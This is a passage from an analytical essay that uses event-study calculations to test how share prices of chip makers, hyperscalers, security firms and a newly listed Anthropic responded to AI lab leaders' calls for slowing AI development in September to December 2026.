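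These are serious problems for share prices in general, and higher yields hurt fast-growing companies most. But investors also expect a lot of future growth from software and cybersecurity companies, and their shares rose strongly. Expensive oil also doesn't explain why Coherent lost 13% while CrowdStrike gained 14%.

Investors also mostly expected the rate rise already. 罗's newspaper put its probability at 92.4%. Prices should already have reflected most of the effect of such a likely event, so only Monday's change in the probability could have moved them much. Oil and interest rates may well explain the S&P 500's small loss, and perhaps a point or so of the chip index's fall, but they are poor explanations for the rest.

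SoftBank's fall is harder to interpret because Altman's remark about the listing affected SoftBank directly. A listing would have given SoftBank a market price for its OpenAI stake and an easier way to sell some of it. SoftBank had also borrowed heavily to invest in OpenAI. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a new loan that exceeded the company's $10 billion target. The article appeared on Tuesday, so the size of the loan may have become public too late to explain Monday's fall. But investors already knew that SoftBank depended on OpenAI. Dan Baker of Morningstar told Chan that the fall probably reflected the chance that regulators would slow AI development, though the delayed listing could explain much of it on its own.

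The falls in two other Asian shares are clearer evidence, because neither company depended on OpenAI's listing in the same way. When Chan reported, the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix was down 5.3% and the Japanese memory-chip maker Kioxia was down 6%.

### Why chip makers fell while their customers rose

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon gained 1.6% on average, about 7.5 percentage points more than the chip index. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson suggested to Roytburg that they rose because hyperscalers have to keep building data centres while AI improves quickly, but can stop and earn money from their existing capacity if progress slows. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which made its cash flow surge.

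Investors' behaviour in July supports Luria's argument. Alphabet reported the largest quarterly profit in corporate history, with cloud revenue up 82%, but its shares had their worst day of the year. According to Roytburg, investors fixated on Alphabet's plan to spend up to $205 billion in 2026, up from $91 billion in 2025. If Roytburg is right, a cut in spending might lift the shares.

The savings would have to be large, however. For a hypothetical hyperscaler worth $4 trillion, a 3% gain is $120 billion. Postponing $200 billion of spending by six months saves only about $10 billion at an interest rate of 10% a year. To justify the gain, investors would have to expect the company to spend roughly $20 billion less every year for more than six years without losing much revenue. That is possible, but it would require much more than a short delay.

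Amazon doesn't fit the explanation well. Luria expected it to benefit, but its shares fell. It still did much better than the chip makers.

The split is also less unusual than it looks. Earlier in the year, many investors had bought chip shares and sold hyperscalers' shares because they thought chip makers were taking most of the profit from the boom. Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo calculated that the correlation between the two groups fell to −0.31 in July, a record low, meaning that one group tended to rise when the other fell. Any bad news about spending might have led investors to reverse both trades at once, producing the pattern seen on 14 September.

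A rough calculation shows how much the test statistic depends on the correlation between chip shares and hyperscalers' shares. Suppose chip shares have a daily standard deviation of 3.5% and hyperscalers' shares 2%. If their correlation is 0.5, as it might be in calmer times, the gap between their returns has a standard deviation of 3.0%, and a gap of 7.5 points gives a test statistic of about 2.5. With July's correlation of −0.31, the standard deviation rises to 4.5% and the test statistic falls to about 1.6.

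Differences among chip companies are more informative. Nvidia fell 3.36%, while ASML fell 7.25% and Teradyne, which makes machines for testing chips, fell 13.3%. Customers buy most of ASML's and Teradyne's machines to expand production. If chip factories planned to raise output from 100 units to 140 but raised it only to 120, they would make 86% as many chips as planned but need only half as much new equipment.

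Shares in makers of optical parts, which connect the chips in large data centres, also fell much further than Nvidia's. 金融界 explains that these companies' expected growth depends on ever larger clusters of chips. Investors therefore seem to have worried more about how fast AI infrastructure would grow than about demand for Nvidia's current products. However, shares in smaller suppliers tend to fall further than Nvidia's in any selloff, so some of the difference may be unrelated to the slowdown.

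### Would a slowdown reduce demand for chips?

Emmanuel Cau, who leads European equity strategy at Barclays, told 郑 that investors were asking whether safer AI would mean less capital spending and slower growth. The effect on spending and growth depends on which activities the labs slow down.

The financial world distinguishes between delaying releases, training less and building fewer data centres. If a lab finishes a model in October but tests it until December, it has already used the chips for training, and the extra testing needs computing too. Training less often may not reduce demand either. A lab that trains four models a year on 100,000 chips each could switch to two models on 200,000 chips each, and might then need twice as many chips at a time. Chip makers are certain to lose sales only if their customers cut spending on data centres, and the large cloud companies had announced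 no such cut.

Analysts at the research firm Bernstein also thought the market had overreacted. 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026) reports their argument that a slowdown is not a pause, and that demand for AI chips, which already exceeded supply, comes more from running existing models than from training new ones. Luria doubted that a slowdown was happening, because no lab had announced a moratorium on training, and thought that companies either all race or all agree to slow down.

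These are good arguments against expecting a large fall in chip sales, but a 5% fall in share prices could still have been rational. Investors may have thought a cut in spending was unlikely, but more likely than it had seemed on Friday. Demand for chips to run models for customers grows partly because each new generation can do more work, so it might also grow more slowly if labs took longer to produce the next one.

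Dan Ives, a technology analyst also cited by Roytburg, argued instead that a slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic would give software companies, Meta and other developers of AI models time to catch up. He added that China would not slow down. The rise in Meta's shares and software shares fits his argument.

Shares in the Chinese lab Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, fell 9.1% in Hong Kong, and shares in its Chinese rival MiniMax fell 6.5%, according to 财新网. Zhipu had just announced that it would raise $5 billion, partly by selling new shares, which often lowers a company's share price, but that doesn't explain MiniMax's fall. Investors in Hong Kong apparently saw the weekend's news as bad for AI companies in general, even those that might have caught up during a slowdown.

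### Danger, delay or protection from rivals?

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the extinction statement of 2023, which had no clear effect on share prices. In 2026 they also proposed a slowdown, and chip shares had their worst day in more than two months. This suggests that investors care more about what lab leaders intend to do than about how dangerous they think AI is, though the comparison covers only two days and market conditions had changed a great deal between them.

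The fall in chip shares is evidence against the simplest form of the hype claim, which predicts a gain for chip makers. The shares fell even though Amodei described AI progress as drastically faster than before. The gains at Alphabet and Microsoft, which have stakes in the labs or own one, are weak evidence for the hype claim, because Meta gained more than Microsoft without owning one of the labs whose leaders had made the headlines.

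Investors may also have expected regulation to protect the leading labs. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing its IPO when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Rules that preserved the current order would help Anthropic but hurt companies trying to catch up, including Meta. An expectation of such rules would be consistent with chip makers' shares falling and Alphabet's rising. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares, so there was no direct measure of whether investors thought the labs would benefit. The fall in SoftBank's shares suggests that investors did not expect OpenAI to benefit, although the delayed listing makes this weak evidence.

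Price moves in software and security shares help distinguish fear of danger from expectations of a slowdown. Slower progress would ease February's fear that AI would replace business software, so it makes sense that ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose.

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks gained about 13.5% on average, more than twice as much as the software companies. Relief about competition could explain part of this gain, since Anthropic's code scanner competes with cybersecurity companies. If that relief raised share prices in both groups by roughly 6%, something specific to security would explain the remaining 7.5 or so percentage points.

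Fear of AI attacks may explain why cybersecurity companies gained. Amodei had just described AI agents taking over the internet, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said the week before that cybersecurity would probably be the next major use of AI. This would support only part of the argument that danger forces companies to buy AI for defence. If customers had to buy more AI, chip makers should also have gained, but they did not.

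The subtraction assumes that slower AI progress is worth as much to a security company as to Adobe, which may not be true. Investors who sold chip shares may also have put some of the money into shares that had fallen earlier in the year.

### The implied chance of a pause

In Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), published at the end of May, the private investor Peter McCluskey tried to estimate what a government-enforced pause would cost shareholders. He assumes that an international agency imposes drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028. During the pause, spending on training falls by 90%, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their normal speed. Afterwards, governments allow progress at about half the rate of an unregulated industry.

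In the model's median case, the announcement lowers semiconductor shares by 56.2%, hyperscalers by 34.1% and the S&P 500 by 27.8%. Frontier labs lose 68.9% of their value. Some of the loss comes from panic and forced selling, and after a year the S&P 500 is still down 17.6%.

In the formula from the first section, a price change equals the change in an event's probability times the loss if it happens. Given these losses, if fear of McCluskey's pause caused the whole 5.86% fall in the chip index, investors raised the pause's probability by 10.4 percentage points. The table compares the price changes this increase implies for other shares with the actual changes. The actual figure for hyperscalers is the average for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

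| | Loss in McCluskey's pause | Change if the pause became 10.4 points likelier | Actual change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | −56.2% | −5.9% | −5.9% |
| Hyperscalers | −34.1% | −3.6% | +1.6% |
| S&P 500 | −27.8% | −2.9% | −0.5% |

The actual changes don't fit. Even if fear of the pause caused the S&P 500's entire loss, the probability of a pause rose by only 1.7 points, which would have lowered chip shares by about 1%.

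Using the abnormal return instead of the raw return doesn't solve the problem. Dividing 4.9% by 56.2% gives an increase of 8.7 points, but the calculation is inconsistent because chip shares lose almost exactly twice as much as the S&P 500 in McCluskey's model, so a beta of 2 would remove nearly the whole effect of a pause from the abnormal return. The −4.9% must come mostly from something that hurt chip makers without hurting the rest of the market the way McCluskey expects a pause to.

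McCluskey's estimates may be wrong. One reader of *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* on the forum LessWrong objected that investors who sell one kind of share usually buy another, so the money doesn't disappear. In the model, companies outside AI lose 12% at first. If investors moved their money into those companies instead, the S&P 500 would fall much less. The model also assumes that AI keeps surprising investors until the pause, which gives chip makers more to lose in 2028 than in 2026. If a pause today would cause only half the loss, the implied increase in probability doubles.

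The hyperscalers' gains are the bigger difficulty. McCluskey expects them to lose revenue they would have earned from better AI, while Luria expects them to save money on data centres. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on how severe the limits are. The lost revenue should exceed the savings under a long and strict pause, but investors on 14 September seem to have expected something milder.

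A strict pause was politically unlikely anyway. President Trump played down the risks on Sunday, then on Monday opposed Amodei's call and said the United States could not slow down. Vice President Vance warned that AI companies' requests for regulation might be a "Trojan horse", although House Speaker Mike Johnson supported guardrails, according to 罗.

A temporary delay fits the prices better. A six-month delay to all profits would lower a chip maker's value by 4.7%, almost the same as the index's abnormal return. A roughly even chance of a one-year delay would have the same effect. Amodei had written that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

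Investors may have changed their minds quickly. International Business Times' *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover* (2026) reports that chip shares regained part of their losses on Tuesday, after similar recoveries in Asia. AMD was up $17.18 early in the day, about three quarters of its Monday loss. AMD may not be typical, because it had presented an optimistic forecast for its AI business a few days earlier. But if the whole index had recovered by the same proportion, the remaining loss would match a delay of less than two months.

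## November 2026: a listed laboratory delays its next model

Anthropic had no listed shares when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, so nobody could see how investors thought his proposal would affect the company. On 30 November he published a second essay and announced that Anthropic would delay its next model. The company's shares, which had been listed for eleven days, rose 15.86%. But Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was about to make an announcement about the security of a new kind of encryption, so it is hard to attribute the gain to the essay.

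### A daily price for a leading lab

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 19 November, valuing the company at about $1.1 trillion, nearly three times its private valuation in February. Earlier tests of the hype claim had to rely on substitutes such as SoftBank and Alphabet. The public could now trade shares in a company that trains frontier models and whose chief executive regularly warns about them.

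Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, reached $115.10 and had fallen to $96 by 12:17 p.m., according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*. The rest of the market was falling too. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic’s debut fails* (2026) reports that chip makers' shares fell and that investors saw a 94% chance of an interest rate rise in December.

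Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on release of its next AI model*, describes a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the same day. More than 100 people called for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September, spoke. The shares had no earlier market price, so nobody can measure the protest's effect on them.

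The table gives Anthropic's closing prices. The approximate figures follow from reported percentage changes.

| Trading day | Price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17.1% from the offer price |
| 20 November | $88.91 | −8.5% |
| 23 and 24 November | $81.91 | −7.9% over two days |
| 25 November | about $82.80 | +1% |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% |
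| 1 December | about $110.80 | +4% |
| 2 December | about $111.80 | +1% |
| 3 December | about $121.00 | +8.3% |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | −5.5% |

### The Riemann proof and a market rout

On Friday 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). This was unusually clear news about AI capabilities, so if such news raises the value of a frontier lab, Anthropic's shares should have risen.

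They fell 8.5%. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that the Nasdaq lost 5.3% that day and Nvidia 14%. Bomey mentions tighter credit, doubts about AI spending, an accounting investigation at Nvidia and local votes against data centres, but not the proof. 凤凰网's *英伟达暴跌14%，Anthropic IPO次日险破发* (2026) also mentions fears of higher interest rates and the unwinding of crowded trades, and reports that the chip index fell about 10.7%.

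Whether Anthropic did better or worse than the Nasdaq's move would predict depends on its beta. A beta of 1 gives an abnormal return of −3.2%, a beta of 1.6 gives roughly zero, and a beta of 2 gives +2.1%. All three are plausible for an AI company, and one earlier day of trading is too little data to choose between them. With this much uncertainty, the proof could have added 5% to Anthropic's value, or about $65 billion, without a detectable effect.

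The right event date is also unclear. A computer checked the proof in the language Lean, and the Lean community certified it on Saturday, so cautious investors might have waited until Monday to react. Over Monday and Tuesday, Anthropic's shares fell another 7.9% while the chip index rose 5%. This is some evidence against a large delayed reaction, though other news dominated both days. Investors may also have been impressed by the proof but seen no reason to pay more for the shares, because Anthropic earns its money from customers who use Claude, and a proof in number theory doesn't obviously bring in more of them.

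### The second essay

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks to give the company time to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei would extend it if progress was too slow. He said no particular incident had prompted it.

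Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to develop the next one. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Amodei still opposed a general pause, but he wanted laws that would require independent testing and make every frontier lab wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

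Anthropic's value rose by about $190 billion, to $1.42 trillion, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. These measures should have lowered it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, postponing all of the company's future profits by six weeks would reduce its value by 1.1%, or about $13 billion. Losing customers to rivals would reduce it further, and Amodei called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

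### Why chip shares did not fall this time

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index rose 2.74% on 30 November, but had fallen 5.86% on the first trading day after the September essay. Investors had more reason to worry in September, when the leaders of several labs endorsed a slowdown of unknown length. In November, Amodei gave a minimum length for one company's delay. If Anthropic accounted for a tenth of demand for AI chips, and all of its demand came six weeks late, chip makers would lose only about 0.1% of their value.

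金融界's *AI竞速“踩刹车”！Anthropic、OpenAI掌门人齐发声* (2026) reports that, on the same day as Anthropic's delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligent AI may exceed human abilities. They gave few details, so investors had little basis for lowering their forecasts of chip sales.

A gain of 2.74% was also a small move for chip shares that month. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the index rose 14.03% on Monday 23 November and fell 7.88% on Tuesday. Nvidia's shares rose 30% on Monday after its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the index's rise had nothing to do with AI warnings. *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Huang had resigned on 17 November over an affair with a former executive of a cloud company under investigation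 for alleged export violations.

Tuesday's fall has no equally clear cause. CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) mentions lingering questions about the AI boom. *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (Choe, 2026) notes that much of the rest of the market rose. Since 1994, the chip index had only twice before gained at least 10% one day and lost at least 7% the next. Ehsan took the quick reversal as a sign that Monday's buyers were not very committed.

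If the index's daily standard deviation was 6% in late November, even a repeat of September's 5.86% fall would have been an ordinary daily move. So the rise on 30 November is only weak evidence that investors had stopped worrying about a slowdown.

### Encryption rumours

The RSA-2048 encryption standard protects much of today's internet traffic. A powerful enough quantum computer could break it, so the US standards agency NIST has promoted replacements designed to resist quantum computers. Over the weekend before the essay, rumours spread that an AI lab had found a way to break RSA-2048 without a quantum computer. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard this from a "few people", according to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*.

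Anthropic's actual papers were about the replacements. They describe an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the mathematical problems behind two of the replacement standards faster than known methods, but only on a quantum computer. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the work weakens the two standards only slightly and that Anthropic saw no real-world risk. Investors learned this in stages. All times below are New York time.

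| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Weekend | Rumours about RSA-2048 spread |
| Monday, about 6:15 a.m. | A German financial site reports that an Anthropic engineer's cryptic post has fed the speculation |
| Before 9:30 a.m. | Amodei publishes the essay |
| 9:30 a.m. | Anthropic's shares open about 7% higher |
| Morning | Reuters reports that Anthropic plans an announcement about quantum-resistant encryption |
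| 10:53 a.m. | A news site reports that a cryptographer has seen the paper and calls it "very significant" |
| 4 p.m. | The shares close 15.86% higher |
| 4:53 p.m. | A technology site reports that cryptographers consider the result real but theoretical |
| Evening | Anthropic publishes the papers |

The German article *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026) shows that investors were connecting the rumours with Anthropic's shares before the market opened. The opening gain of 7% came after both the rumours and the essay, so its timing can't separate their effects. The other nine percentage points came later, while the Reuters report and cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's remarks were spreading. Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026) reports that the result appeared to have come entirely from prompting Claude. The timing makes the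 encryption news a better explanation than the essay for the later gain, although some investors may have needed a few hours to digest Amodei's essay, which is more than 4,000 words long.

Share gains at security companies suggest the same thing. Cloudflare rose 11.9%, Palo Alto Networks 10.1%, Zscaler 8.8% and CrowdStrike 8.3%. 정 links these gains to the Reuters report, and companies that have to replace their encryption sooner would presumably spend more on security. But Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike rose even more after the September essay, when there was no encryption report, so Monday's gains may have had other causes too.

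Tuesday's prices are a partial test of whether investors had bought the shares because they thought Anthropic could break the internet's security. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, had reported shortly after Monday's close that the work would not threaten today's encryption, and the papers confirmed this. If that was why investors had bought, the price should have fallen, but it rose another 4%. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, called the announcement far less pressing than the rumours but noted that the shares were holding their gains.

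The test is only partial. Wired had already suggested on Monday that the work had nothing to do with RSA, so Monday's closing price may have reflected the milder version. The papers also showed that Claude could do original research in cryptography, which investors might value even if nobody's data was at risk.

### Safety, a rebound or a rally?

정 reports that some market watchers thought the safety measures had increased trust in Anthropic. This could explain some of the opening gain, but it's hard to believe that it explains all 15.86%. If a serious AI accident would destroy 80% of the company's value, the delay and the other measures would have to lower its probability by about 20 percentage points to justify the gain. And the head of research at CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told reporters that neither a 14-day wait nor one of 60 to 90 days was enough to contain the risk.

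Investors could have welcomed the essay for other reasons. Rules that made every lab wait between models might protect Anthropic's position, and the company may have seemed far enough ahead to keep its lead despite a delay. A few weeks earlier, the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. But the six-week delay applied only to Anthropic, and governments had not yet adopted the rules that would bind its rivals.

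The shares were also recovering before the essay. They closed at $81.91 on Tuesday, below the offer price. On Friday 27 November they gained 10.98%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026), while the Nasdaq rose 2.31%. 정 suggests that bargain hunters contributed to Monday's rise, but the shares had closed on Friday 11% above the offer price, so anyone who bought them on Monday had missed the lowest prices.

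Other AI shares also rose that week. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) compares Anthropic's gain with those of CoreWeave (23%) and Nebius (18%), which rent computing capacity to AI developers. More than half of Anthropic's weekly gain might therefore reflect a recovery across risky AI shares. On Monday, the Nasdaq rose only 1.45%, so if Anthropic's beta were 2, the wider market would account for about three percentage points of its 15.86% gain that day.

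Alphabet's 7.4% gain on Monday also suggests that investors were buying more than Anthropic. Even a 15% stake in Anthropic would have gained only about $29 billion, less than 1% of Alphabet's value of $3 trillion or more. Anthropic's rise could also have lifted the market. Jim Cramer of CNBC argued that Anthropic had replaced Nvidia as the market's most important share.

This episode fits the hype claim more closely than any other since 2023, because a lab's shares soared amid a rumour that its technology could do enormous damage. In *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, Tangermann (2026) thought the publicity alone was enough to revive the shares. But most of the frightening talk came from outside the company and concerned a specific technical ability rather than catastrophe in general.

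### Six days of history and few shares to trade

Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the essay, far too few for a normal estimation window. Those days give five daily returns, because the first day had no previous close. The standard deviation of the five returns is at least 7.5%, which is the figure if the shares lost the same percentage on 23 and 24 November.

Five observations are also too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, so the cutoff for significance rises from 1.96 to about 2.8. On these figures, a gain on 30 November would have needed to reach about 22%, or roughly $270 billion in company value, to be significant. The calculation uses raw returns because five days are far too few to estimate a beta as well.

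The price is even harder to interpret because few shares can be traded. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the offering by selling roughly 7% of the company at $83 a share, and lock-up agreements prevent insiders from selling for 180 days. The shares sold in the offering account for about $14 billion of the $190 billion gain on 30 November. The rest is the price increase multiplied by shares that hardly anyone could yet sell.

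With so few shares available, a modest number of buyers can move the price a long way, and sceptics may struggle to borrow shares to bet against the company. Investors traded 335.5 million shares on 30 November, about a third of the number sold in the offering. This was 2.3 times Friday's volume, but US markets close early on the day after Thanksgiving, and hourly volume rose by only about a quarter. Comparing daily totals therefore greatly overstates how many extra buyers and sellers the essay and the encryption report brought in.

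The shares continued to move sharply without an obvious cause. On 2 December they opened at $106.65, nearly 4% below the previous close, and had reached $112.71 by 10:20 a.m., according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). The only news the article listed from the previous 24 hours was a notice about a shareholder lawsuit against Nvidia.

### Prices in early December

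On 3 December the shares rose another 8.3% to close at a record, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). Anthropic was also about to join the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, according to *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026). This gave investors a reason to buy that was unrelated to safety or capabilities, since funds that track the index have to buy the shares of any company that joins it, and other investors often buy before they do.

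On 4 December Anthropic's shares reached $124.17 soon after the opening but dropped to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m., according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). AI shares fell widely that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq lost 2.37% and Nvidia 7.81%, after news that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months and that Nvidia was likely to miss a deadline to file its quarterly report. Even after the morning's drop, Anthropic's shares were about 25% above their last price before Amodei announced the delay.
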